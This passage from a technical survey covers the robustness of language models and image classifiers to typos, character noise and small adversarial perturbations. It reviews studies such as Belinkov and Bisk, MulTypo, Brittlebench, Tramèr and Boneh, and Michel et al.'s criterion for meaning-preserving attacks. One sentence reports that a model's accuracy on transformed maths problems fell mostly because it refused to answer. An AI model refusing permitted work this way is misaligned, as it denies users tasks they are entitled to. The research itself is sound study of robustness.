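| All three | 31.29 | 30.04 | 29.81 | 31.60 |

Training on one type of noise almost completely removed the damage from that type but barely helped with others. Training on scrambled words even lowered the score on keyboard typos from 6.40 to 3.00.

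The filters give a plausible reason for this. Training on fully random words left the weights within each filter close to equal, so the filter roughly averaged the letters and ignored their order. A model that ignores order can handle any scrambling, including mild forms such as swaps. The model trained on random orders scored 33.44 on swaps, while training on swaps gave only 2.19 on fully random words. But ignoring order doesn't help with keyboard typos, which introduce letters that don't belong in the word.

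Belinkov and Bisk also built a model that averages the letters of each word. In German, it scored 27.53 on both clean and scrambled text, but 3.34 on keyboard typos. In Czech, it scored only 3.73 even on clean text, possibly because Czech words have more complicated forms.

The mixture of all three noises gave good results on every test, at a cost of 3.5 points on clean text. However, the mixture of random order and keyboard typos scored only 15.59 on natural errors, barely more than clean training. Mixing helped with the noises in the mixture and not with the one outside it. When Belinkov and Bisk looked at about 40 of the German errors, they found that 34% came from the sound of the word, as when somebody writes "Tud" for "Tut", and 32% were missing letters. None of the four synthetic noises produces either. (A later mixture by Karpukhin and colleagues did carry over to natural errors.)

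The score of 34.59 for training on natural errors probably overstates how well the method works. The training and test errors both came from the same German collection, which covers 1,344 words with an average of 2.5 misspellings each, or roughly 3,400 in total. A model could do well by learning that list without learning how Germans misspell words in general. Belinkov and Bisk did check that the test still had about as many unseen words as before despite the overlap, but this doesn't show how the model would do on misspellings from a different source.

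In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Robert Geirhos and colleagues found a similar pattern in images. Classifiers trained on one kind of distortion did better than people on that distortion and very badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did not make a classifier robust to uniform noise, although both look grainy to people.

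Local shifts are therefore a family of different problems. A developer who knows that a shift is local knows that some rule describes it, but training on the wrong rule may achieve nothing. This supports Michel's view that local shifts need specific treatment, and suggests that the treatment often has to be designed for a particular kind of local shift.

### Typos in large language models

Character noise is a smaller problem for large language models, which were trained on a great deal of misspelled web text, than it was for earlier systems, but it hasn't disappeared. Machine translation systems in 2017 lost most of their score, while large models typically lose a few points, although the tests use different measures and usually lighter noise.

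*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents MulTypo, a program that imitates typing errors in twelve languages. The user chooses how many typos to add per word of text. The program picks words with a probability proportional to the square root of their length, so a nine-letter word is 1.5 times as likely to get a typo as a four-letter one. It then replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, inserts an extra letter, deletes one, or swaps two adjacent letters. It only swaps letters that a touch typist types with different hands, since such swaps usually happen when one hand gets ahead of the other. It never changes numbers, whether written as digits or words.

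On average, English speakers judged 10 of 15 sentences with MulTypo's errors to be natural, compared with about 5 of 15 with errors generated without regard to keyboard layout. MulTypo's errors looked more natural in every language tested except Arabic.

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families. The harm from typos depended on the task. With one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models' scores hardly changed on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, but fell from just over 50 to about 45 on questions about a passage. Typos did more harm in school maths, where the Gemma models' scores fell from about 48 to 33 with four typos for every ten words.

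The language mattered too. These are the losses at one typo per ten words, as a percentage of the score on clean text:

| Family | English | German | Russian | Hindi | Bengali |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | gain of 2.0 | 1.5 | 11.9 | 9.4 | 10.6 |
| Qwen | 5.6 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| OLMo | 3.0 | 6.4 | 15.8 | 8.6 | 5.9 |

In most cases, character noise lowered scores less in English and German than in Hindi and Bengali. OLMo's small loss in Bengali means little because its score on clean text was only 20.3. Among Gemma models, the loss fell with size, from 9.9% for the smallest to 3.7% for the largest, but the smallest and largest Qwen models both lost 5.7%.

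MulTypo may understate the harm real errors do. Zhao and colleagues compared it with misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and with random errors on one 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. With seven errors for every ten words, the model scored 38.8 on school maths with MulTypo, 16.4 with the Wikipedia errors and 12.0 with random ones. The Wikipedia collection also includes edits that replaced a word with one of a different meaning, which must explain some of the gap. Still, the old difference between synthetic and natural noise seems to persist.

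### How much of a score depends on the form of the question

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested both commercial and open models. It took eight existing benchmarks and altered the questions in ways that should not change the answers. Some alterations add typos or extra spaces, split or merge words, or delete small words such as "the". Others put characters around the prompt, add context such as a persona, or paraphrase the question. To check the riskiest alterations, a language model judged 2,400 altered questions and found that only five had lost something essential. Human experts judged a smaller sample and agreed with the model 94% of the time.

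They wanted to separate questions that are hard from questions whose wording happens to trip a model up. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a version of a question correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Then

variance of Y = (variance between questions of the average score) + (average variance within a question)

The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total. Suppose a model answers four versions each of two questions. It gets every version of one question right and half the versions of the other. The first term is 0.0625 and the second is 0.125, so the brittleness is 0.125/0.1875, or about 67%.

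For most of the open models, roughly half the variance was within questions. For the two commercial models, the share was lower but still above a quarter. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so the within-question variance also includes any randomness in the model's answers, and they treat it as an upper bound.

The score is also easy to misread because it is a share of the total variation in a model's results. If a model answers 99 of 100 questions correctly in all four versions, and the last one correctly in three of the four, it makes one mistake in 400 attempts, yet its brittleness is 75%. A high score can mean that there is little other variation, and Romanou and colleagues give a similar explanation for the high brittleness of MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions.

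For each of six multiple-choice benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues took the accuracy loss from the most harmful word-level change, then averaged the six losses. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.49 points and GPT-5, with its reasoning set to minimal, lost 9.32. The six open models, from the Llama and Qwen families, lost between 7.08 and 9.42. These are worst cases over several kinds of change, so typos alone did less harm. On MMLU, typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by about 2%. The default setting gives every word a 50% chance of a typo, far more than people normally make.

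Padding the prompt with spaces, new lines or quotation marks sometimes did more harm than typos, lowering the smallest Llama model's score by 21.6 points in the worst case. Padding is also a local shift, and the rule that produces it is even simpler.

A single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases, though a swap between two models is enough to count. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, falls to 0.94 when two neighbours swap. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 when the prompt contained no worked examples, so the order stayed mostly intact. Quotation marks and new lines around the prompt changed the order substantially, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.67.

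Average accuracy can hide some of the instability, because a change to the text can also turn wrong answers into right ones. In *perturber*, which presents a program for making such changes, Tran (2026) reports that replacing words with ones people often confuse with them hardly changed any model's average accuracy on a set of science questions, but changed about fifty of each model's answers.

### Which models, and how much noise

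High accuracy on clean text does not guarantee robustness to character noise. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tests how well 41 open models identify what a user wants from a short request. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate on clean requests, but typos reduced its accuracy almost nine times as much as they reduced that of its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. Lowercasing the requests did not measurably harm the models that were reasonably good at the task, although it can change more characters than a typo does.

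The effect of typos also varies between benchmarks. In *LANTERN* (2026), accuracy on MMLU fell steadily as typos increased, while accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, showed no clear trend. The paper's explanation is that the difficulty of the questions masks the effect of the typos. Another possible explanation is that small models get so few of these questions right that their accuracy has little room to fall.

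Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, one of the most recent models in this literature, and four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They changed one letter or swapped two in 10% of the words and measured accuracy on four benchmarks of reading, common sense and school maths. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a similar test of keyboard typos on five open models, but that test left numbers unchanged.

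| Test | Models | Noise | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Romanou and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5, six open models | Worst of several word-level changes | 6.5 to 9.4 |
| *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, phi-4 | Keyboard typos, numbers protected | 1.4 to 4.2, depending on the benchmark |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3.5-9B | Typos in 10% of words, including numbers | 11.2 to 17.2 |
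| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5.4, reasoning off | The same | 9.3 (keyboard), 5.0 (swaps) |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5.4, high reasoning | The same | 14.7 (keyboard), 8.7 (swaps) |

The losses that Zhu and colleagues found are larger partly because their typos can change numbers. If "14 apples" becomes "41 apples", the question is different. They looked at maths problems that the open models had solved on clean text. After swaps, the models got 77% of these wrong if a number had changed, and 33% if none had. So a good part of the loss in maths isn't a failure of robustness, although 33% is still a high failure rate.

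Step-by-step reasoning, which could let a model work out the intended words before answering, helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly. Romanou and colleagues found that it reduced the average loss from typos, deleted words and extra spaces from 2.79 points to 2.38. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's loss was larger with reasoning than without. But they used only 100 questions from each benchmark, and for keyboard typos the difference was about 22 questions out of 400, so chance may explain some of it.

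Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, found some models much more resilient, even to stranger changes. They took problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, and transformed them in 13 reversible ways, such as spelling every word backwards or writing the text in a zigzag on a grid. They told the model the rule and asked it to decode the problem before solving it. With reasoning at its highest setting, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 3% on average, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 8%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. Two of the open models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, lost about half their accuracy.

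A word spelled backwards keeps all the information in the original, and the model had the rule for recovering it. Typos follow no stated rule and may destroy some of the information. Strong models seem to handle a drastic transformation that they can identify and undo better than their losses on ordinary misspellings would suggest.

All the commercial models in these tests now have newer successors, so the figures describe recent models rather than the best current ones. Greater capability alone had not removed the problem by GPT-5.4, at least at one typo in every ten words. A typical Reddit comment has two errors per hundred words, and the losses would presumably be much smaller at that rate.

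### What changes inside the model

Zhu and colleagues argue that typos harm language models mainly by breaking words into unfamiliar tokens. Part of their evidence is that adding "um" and "you know" to a question lengthens it but barely lowers accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on school maths was 84.5% on clean text, 84.0% with these fillers and 56.9% with swapped letters.

Their more direct test is less convincing. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 500 maths problems with either typos or harmless extra words, keeping the number of tokens the same. It solved 66.2% with the extra words, 64.2% with keyboard typos and 68.2% with swaps, although both kinds of typo broke up about the same share of tokens. In a larger analysis, more broken tokens went with more wrong answers, but the analysis combined light and heavy noise, and heavier noise both breaks up more words and destroys more information.

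Scanning errors, in which software mistakes one character for another, broke up more words than swaps did, but they did less harm to Llama-3.3-70B, which solved 95% of the maths problems on clean text, 91% with scanning errors and 79% with swaps. Zhu and colleagues conclude that breaking up a word isn't enough to cause the harm, and that the pieces have to be unfamiliar. The comparison used 100 questions per benchmark.

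The researchers also examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences a model's processing of the others. Broken words often attracted more attention than their share of the text. Suppressing this attention reduced accuracy by up to 31 points, apparently because the model relies on the pieces to work out the intended word. Replacing the attention pattern with the one from the clean text did not help either, because the tokens in the attended positions were still wrong. Restoring both the attention and the embeddings recovered between 45% and 71% of the lost accuracy in three of the four models.

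The effect is harder to follow from layer to layer. Chan and colleagues compared GPT-2's internal states on clean and altered text using centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure. Of six kinds of change, including synonyms and shuffled tokens, random characters and keyboard typos left the states least similar to the originals. But a typo usually changes the number of tokens, so the tenth token of the noisy text may belong to a different word from the tenth token of the clean text. They acknowledge that their scores for typos mix this misalignment with real changes in the representation.

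Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, avoid most of this difficulty by looking only at the last token of a prompt, where the model has processed everything before it. They also study how words are split into tokens separately from misspelling. The same spelling can usually be split in several ways. For example, "probable" can be one token or "prob" followed by "able". The tokenizer always produces the same split, but a researcher can give the model a different one without changing any letters.

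In tests of OLMo-2-7B at different points in its training, both typos and unusual tokenizations moved the model's internal state from its usual position. For unusual tokenizations, neither the average shift nor its variability disappeared, but both shrank considerably during training, even though the model normally trains on only one tokenization of each text. So part of a typo's effect on a model can occur without any misspelling, and training unintentionally reduces that part.

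In the last layer, the average shift grew during training for both typos and unusual cuts, while in earlier layers it settled. Since only a rescaling step separates the last layer from the one before, the growth may partly reflect the scale of the numbers. But the model computes its next word from the last layer, so any difference that remains there can still change the answer.

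## When does a small change to an input count as adversarial?

A test of adversarial robustness has to limit what the attacker may change. Otherwise the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and a model that answered "dog" would be right. Image researchers usually limit the size of the change. Text has no agreed measure of how large a change is, so Michel and three colleagues proposed a criterion based on meaning.

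### Limits on size

A digital photograph is a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A perturbation δ is a list of amounts to add to those numbers. A norm measures how large δ is, and three norms are common:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest change to any one number

‖δ‖₂ = the square root of the sum of the squared changes

‖δ‖₁ = the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs

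A standard test uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, and allows a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖∞ up to 8/255. Each color value in a photograph, on a scale of 0 to 255, can therefore change by at most 8, which people often can't see.

To find a harmful δ, the attacker computes how the model's loss responds to each number in the image, moves each number a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any that have gone over the limit, and repeats. This procedure, called projected gradient descent, is very effective against undefended models. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with changes of at most 4 out of 255, which reduced its accuracy from about 95.7% on clean images to zero.

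Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, runs such an attack during training. Instead of the average loss on clean examples, the developer minimises

Σᵢ max over δ in S of ℓ(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ; θ)

where S is the set of permitted perturbations. For each training image, the attack looks for the δ in S with the highest loss, and the training step then adjusts θ to lower the loss on that altered image. (One can also read this as preparing for a whole family of test distributions.) The label yᵢ stays the same throughout, so the method assumes that no perturbation in S changes the right answer.

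The attack used in training also has to be strong. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for models trained against an attack that takes a single gradient step. With a limit of 4/255, such a model kept 61.58% accuracy under a much stronger attack. With a limit of 8/255, the model learned to resist only the single-step attack, and it classified 84.89% of clean images correctly but 0.00% of images altered by the stronger attack.

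RobustBench, a public leaderboard, scores defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. AutoAttack pushes nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2025). The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard reaches 75.28% (Bunzel, *VanillaBench*, 2026). The highest figure from 2026 is 76.4%, from Wang's *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*. Wang raised an adversarially trained model's robust accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4% by adding a new final layer that classifies an image by its distance from typical examples of each class. The new layer defeats ordinary gradient attacks for reasons unrelated to robustness, so Wang also attacked smoother stand-ins for the model and tested the resulting images on the real one.

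Some gains from a defence shrink when the attack is designed for that defence. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026), Stalder, Grewe and colleagues add random noise to each image and then smooth it before classification. Their best model scored 74.32% under AutoAttack, against 73.71% for an earlier record-holder that didn't use these steps. Under a version of AutoAttack designed for randomised defences, their model scored 73.00%, though it needed only about a third of the earlier model's training computation.

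Robust models are usually less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design and found that, on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, the adversarially trained models were on average 7.6 points less accurate. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap was 17.5 points. The leaderboard's most robust model classifies 93.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model.

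### Robust to one kind of change, vulnerable to another

Adversarial training can make a model robust to the perturbations in S without making it robust to others. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 model against changes of at most 4/255 to each pixel value, and it classified 71.0% of images correctly under that attack. Accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between this kind of change and one with a limited ‖δ‖₁, which can alter a few pixels drastically. When the second option was instead to rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels, accuracy fell to 8.7%.

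The transfer is worse in one direction than the other. A model trained against the ‖δ‖₁ attack scored 53.1% when the attacker could choose between the two norms. But training on rotations and shifts gave no protection against small changes to every pixel.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that on some tasks no model can resist two kinds of perturbation at once. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature, x₀, usually equals the label, and each of d weak features is the label times a small number η plus random noise. With 10,000 weak features and an η of 0.02, the sum of the weak features averages 200 for the label +1 and −200 for −1, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label about 98% of the time.

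A model should rely on x₀ if an attacker may change every feature by 0.04, because the attacker can then move the average of the sum from 200 to −200 but can move x₀ only from 1 to 0.96. If the attacker may instead change the features by a total of 2, the model should rely on the sum, because the attacker can turn x₀ from +1 into −1 but can move the sum by only 2.

Using both kinds of feature doesn't help. If the attacker shifts all the weak features of an example labelled +1, the result has x₀ near +1 and weak features that average −0.02. Flipping x₀ in an example labelled −1 gives essentially the same result. A classifier that labels one correctly will therefore mislabel the other, so its average error over the two attacks is at least one half. Someone who knew which attack was used could still work out the label in most cases.

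Real images may not behave like this, and Tramèr and Boneh got reasonable results by training on both kinds of attack. For each image, they generated both perturbations and trained on the worse one. With the two norms, the model scored 61.1% against an attacker who could choose either attack. Without any trade-off, it could have reached 66.2%, the score of the weaker of the two specialised models on its own attack. With small changes and rotations, the model scored 65.7%, compared with 71.0% for the model that only had to resist small changes. The computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

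Tramèr and Boneh had less success on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that many researchers considered easy. A model trained against a limit on ‖δ‖∞, the largest change to any pixel, learned filters that ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most pixels in these images are zero, so small changes to all of them have no effect. An attacker limited by a different norm can push a few pixels over the threshold, but a gradient-based search won't find them because the gradient below the threshold is zero. The model therefore seemed robust to attacks under the other norms until Tramèr and Boneh used attacks that don't need gradients. Even when they trained a model on all three norms, its accuracy under attack was only 52%.

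An attacker can also combine perturbations. When Tramèr and Boneh mixed a partial rotation with partial pixel changes, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. In their mixture, an attacker who uses half of the rotation budget has only half of the pixel budget left. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) calls this restriction unreasonable and lets the attacker use both budgets in full.

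More recent models still have the problem. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard for changes limited by ‖δ‖∞ and reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 points. This is evidently the accuracy the models lose when the attacker may also use other norms. Stalder and colleagues' noise and smoothing also helped against attacks limited by ‖δ‖₂, which they had not used in training. They suspect that part of this gain came from hiding useful gradients from the attacker, since the gain shrank under an attack designed to get around the smoothing.

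As with Belinkov and Bisk's typos, the defender has to know which changes to expect.

### Equal size, different meaning

A limit on the size of a change can fail at its purpose, which is to keep the right answer the same. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025), Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with ‖δ‖∞ equal to 240/255. The image still showed a rose hip after they added noise, motion blur or a change in colour saturation, but the fourth change turned it into a picture of something else.

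No limit on ‖δ‖∞ can separate the fourth change from the others, because ‖δ‖∞ is 240/255 for all four. A model that gave the same answer for every change up to that size would wrongly call the fourth picture a rose hip. Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that perfect robustness within a norm may be neither achievable nor desirable.

They therefore define an adversarial perturbation as one that keeps the altered input within the domain of the task, leaves its true label unchanged, and makes the model misclassify it. The size of the change isn't part of the definition and is only a practical way to guess whether the true label has changed.

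To make a better guess, they measure how far a perturbation moves an image towards a different class. A direction u is unsafe if going far enough along it changes the true label. If g(x, u) is the distance one can go from x along u before that happens, then

threat(x, δ) = the largest value, over unsafe directions u, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u)

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is how far δ moves the image along u. If the boundary is 10 units away and δ goes 8 units straight towards it, the threat is 0.8. A perturbation ten times as long has a threat of zero if it is at right angles to every unsafe direction. Nobody knows the true boundaries, so in practice they take the directions from x to training images with other labels.

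In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this measure separated safe from unsafe changes about as well as a leading measure that uses a neural network to compute similarity. Another drawback of the network is that an attacker can fool it too.

The standard CIFAR-10 benchmark may have a milder form of this problem. The rose hip example doesn't show this, because it uses thirty times the usual CIFAR-10 limit, but Stalder and colleagues cite an estimate that people would classify only about 90% of adversarially altered images correctly. If so, the right answer is no longer clear in roughly one image in ten, and the best models are about 14 points below the achievable maximum rather than 24.

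### A criterion for text

An attacker can change a pixel from 120 to 121 without anyone noticing, but readers can usually see any change to a sentence, and the number of changed letters is a poor measure of how much the meaning changed. Much of the early work on attacking translation models avoided this issue by measuring only how much worse the translation became. By that standard, changing "he's very friendly" to "he's very adversarial" would be a successful attack if the translation changed accordingly, even though the model would have translated the new sentence correctly.

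Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed that an attack should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the output. The paper became a thesis chapter, which Michel cited to support the claim that local shifts should be addressed specifically.

Their score needs a measure of similarity between two texts, s, which runs from 0 to 1. Let x be the source sentence, x̂ the altered source, y a human reference translation, and y_M and ŷ_M the model's translations of x and x̂. The relative decrease in translation quality is

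d = (s(y, y_M) − s(y, ŷ_M)) / s(y, y_M)

or zero if the attack happens to improve the translation. They chose a relative measure because some languages are easier to translate than others. A fall from 0.60 to 0.45 and a fall from 0.40 to 0.30 both give d = 0.25.

The success of the attack is

S = s(x, x̂) + d

S is above 1 exactly when d is greater than 1 − s(x, x̂), meaning the output has lost a larger share of its score than the source has lost of its similarity. If x̂ has a similarity of 0.80 to x and the translation loses a quarter of its score, S is 1.05. An attacker who changes nothing gets S = 1, because s is 1 and d is 0, so a score below 1 is worse than leaving the sentence alone.

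### Which similarity?

Whether a change counts as adversarial now depends on the choice of s. People are the best judges of whether two sentences mean the same thing, but having them rate every attack would be too slow and expensive. Michel and colleagues therefore collected human ratings once and used them to choose an automatic measure.

Two people rated each of 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences, with one, two or three changed words, and each of 1,200 pairs of English translations. The scale ran from 0, for a completely different meaning or a meaningless sentence, to 5, for the same meaning in two well-formed sentences. A 4 meant the same meaning with some unnatural expressions. If the two raters disagreed, a third decided.

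The candidates were BLEU, which counts matching words and word sequences, METEOR, which also recognises synonyms and word stems, and chrF, which counts matching sequences of characters. These are their correlations with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement:

| Text | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French source sentences | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

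chrF came first in both languages, although in English its lead over METEOR was too small to be significant. One reason is that a single typo makes a whole word count as wrong under BLEU, while chrF still gives credit for most of the letters.

A correlation of 0.586 is only moderate, however, and chrF did worse on swapped letters, the changes that matter most here. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.383 for sentences with swapped letters, compared with about 0.6 for those with replaced words. Michel and colleagues report that 90% of the French pairs that people rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78 on a scale of 100, but sentences with different meanings can also score above 78. For example, "The drug is not approved" and "The drug is now approved" have a chrF of about 79.

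chrF can also underestimate how much of the meaning a change preserves. Michel mentions later work in which attackers substitute characters that readers can't tell apart from the originals. The meaning stays the same for a person, but chrF counts every substituted character as a difference. chrF is therefore useful for comparing the averages of many attacks, but it can't be used to confirm that any one sentence still means the same.

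### Three attacks on a translator

Michel and colleagues attacked systems that translate French, German and Czech talks into English. To choose a replacement for a word, the attack uses the gradient of an adversarial loss, which grows as the model becomes more likely to get the next word of the translation wrong. If wᵢ and w′ are the embeddings of the old word and the new one, the estimated effect of the replacement is

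(w′ − wᵢ) · (gradient of the adversarial loss at wᵢ)

The attacker computes this for every position and every permitted replacement, and makes the change with the highest value. In these tests it made three changes per sentence.

The three attacks compared differed in which replacements they permitted. The unconstrained attack could use any word in the vocabulary. The nearest-neighbour attack could use only the ten words with the most similar embeddings, which often have related meanings. CharSwap could only swap neighbouring letters inside a word, and the result had to be outside the vocabulary. If no swap worked, it repeated the last letter.

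In "Pourquoi faire cela ?" ("Why do this?"), the unconstrained attack replaced the first word with "construisant" ("building"), and the nearest-neighbour attack replaced it with "interrogez" ("interrogate"). Both replacements changed the meaning of the question, while CharSwap preserved it by only swapping two letters to give "Puorquoi".

The following results are for French to English, with a recurrent neural network that works on whole words:

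| Attack | Source similarity | Relative decrease in output | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CharSwap | 0.866 | 0.236 | 1.10 |
| Unconstrained | 0.743 | 0.256 | 1.00 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.776 | 0.152 | 0.93 |

The unconstrained attack damaged the output most, but it changed the source so much that this damage is about what one would expect, and its overall score is no better than leaving the source unchanged. The nearest-neighbour attack scored even lower. This result and the "interrogez" example suggest that similar embeddings do not reliably indicate similar meaning.

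CharSwap had an advantage against this model, which has a fixed list of 40,000 words and treats every misspelling as the same unknown word, so each swap effectively deletes a word from the input. CharSwap did less damage to models that work with word pieces, with a relative decrease of 0.198 for the recurrent network and 0.179 for a Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It was still the only attack whose average S was above 1 for every model and language.

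CharSwap's lead also depends partly on the choice of chrF, which penalises swapped letters only lightly. Michel and colleagues also scored the source sentences with METEOR. By that measure, CharSwap still preserved more of the source than the nearest-neighbour attack in French, but less in German and Czech.

Two of their examples show how the score works on single sentences. In one, three typos in a sentence about filing more lawsuits reduced the whole translation to "de plus." The source similarity was 0.81 and the relative decrease 0.84, so S was 1.65. In the other, "C'était en Juillet 1969" became "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", and the translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969."

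They list the second as a failed attack, because the source similarity was only 0.54 and the measured decrease was zero. A person would probably disagree, since the misspelled French is easy to read and the translation has lost the month. The similarity is low because the sentence is so short that two typos change most of its character sequences. The measured decrease is zero because the reference translation happened to begin "This is", which made up for the missing "July".

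### Training on the attacks

Earlier work by Ebrahimi and colleagues had suggested that adversarial training makes translators more robust but can lower their quality on clean text. Michel and colleagues asked whether this would still happen if the attacks preserved meaning. For each training pair they minimised

(1 − α) · ℓ(x, y; θ) + α · ℓ(x̂, y; θ)

where x̂ is a freshly attacked version of x. With α = 1 the model sees only attacked sentences, and with α = 0.5 it gives equal weight to both versions. To save time, they made all three changes at once instead of recalculating after each one, which kept training less than twice as slow as usual.

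They then measured chrF on clean text and the relative decrease under a CharSwap attack, here on a scale of 100. The results for French were:

| Training | Clean chrF | Decrease under CharSwap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 55.67 | 23.60 |
| CharSwap only | 55.60 | 15.72 |
| Half CharSwap, half clean | 55.88 | 16.08 |
| Unconstrained only | 53.39 | 25.67 |
| Half unconstrained, half clean | 55.55 | 24.92 |

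Training only on CharSwap inputs reduced the model's vulnerability by a third and barely lowered its score on clean text. When the model was trained only on unconstrained attacks, its clean-text score fell by 2.3 points and it became slightly more vulnerable. Results were similar in German and Czech. CharSwap training reduced the loss under attack from 24.94 to 17.19 in German and from 24.11 to 16.46 in Czech, and lowered clean chrF by less than half a point.

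Michel and colleagues attribute the drop in translation quality on clean text to training labels that no longer fit their inputs. An unconstrained attack may change the meaning of the French sentence, but the training pair still contains the original English translation. The model then wrongly learns that "construisant faire cela ?" means "Why do this?" That translation is still correct for the misspelled "Puorquoi faire cela ?" The explanation fits the results at α = 0.5, where most of the damage disappears because the model also sees the correct pairs.

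If the set of allowed changes S includes some that alter the right answer, adversarial training teaches the model to ignore differences that matter. For example, an image classifier trained against every change of up to 240/255 would learn to answer "rose hip" for some pictures that no longer show one. A good defence, like a fair attack, therefore requires changes that preserve meaning.

Unconstrained training failed to improve robustness even at α = 0.5, when clean quality had nearly recovered, so mismatched labels don't fully explain the failure. A simpler explanation is that the test used CharSwap, which misspells words, while the unconstrained attack replaces words with other known words and so adds no misspellings to the training data. Tramèr and Boneh's image models similarly failed on perturbations that were not in their training. One way to separate the two explanations would be to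 train on a different change that preserves meaning, such as replacing words with true synonyms, and test on CharSwap.

The experiment supports part of Michel's claim about local shifts. A defence based on a suitable transformation worked with almost no loss of performance on unperturbed text, while one based on an unsuitable transformation did not work. But Michel and colleagues did not compare CharSwap training with a general-purpose method for distribution shift, which the stronger claim would require. They also did not train a model on random letter swaps, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from choosing the most harmful swaps and how much from training on misspelled words of any kind.

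## What can a defender do who knows the transformation?

A defender who knows the transformation T behind a local shift can use T to generate training data, as Belinkov and Bisk did with typos. They can also undo T before the model receives the input, represent the input in a form that T hardly changes, or prove that no change permitted by T would alter the model's answer.

A developer who only expects next year's texts to be about different topics can't use any of these methods, because they have no rule to sample from, no original text to restore, and no list of changes to ignore or prove a guarantee for. So Michel was right that local shifts can be addressed specifically. It is less clear how well the last three methods work and what their drawbacks are.

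### Undoing typos

Most transformations have no exact inverse, so a spelling corrector has to guess. The classic approach picks the original word x that best explains the typed word x̃:

P(x | x̃) is proportional to p(x) · P(x̃ | x)

Here p(x) is how likely the word x is in its context, and P(x̃ | x) is how often typists turn x into x̃. Suppose somebody types "aut", "at" is ten times as common as "aunt", and typists drop an n three times as often as they insert a u. Then "at" is the better guess by ten to three. If the previous word is "my", p(x) changes and "aunt" becomes the better guess.

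Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, trained a neural network to correct misspellings before the text reaches a classifier. The network receives each word as its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" are identical in this form, so swapping a word's interior letters doesn't change the network's input. The network reads the whole sentence in both directions and predicts the correct word at each position. Training requires only ordinary text with random misspellings, so the same network can serve many classifiers.

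The recogniser has a vocabulary of 10,000 words. When it can't identify a word, it can pass the word on unchanged, replace it with the neutral word "a", or use a second recogniser, which has a vocabulary of 78,000 words but is less accurate overall.

The classifier was BERT, a 2018 language model, which judged whether film reviews were positive. The attacker could swap, drop, add or replace one or two letters per review, but only inside words of at least four letters. The attack tried every permitted edit until the answer changed. In a sample of 50 successful attacks, 48 left the review's sentiment unchanged for human readers.

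| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Training on random typos | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Adversarial training | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary spell-checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
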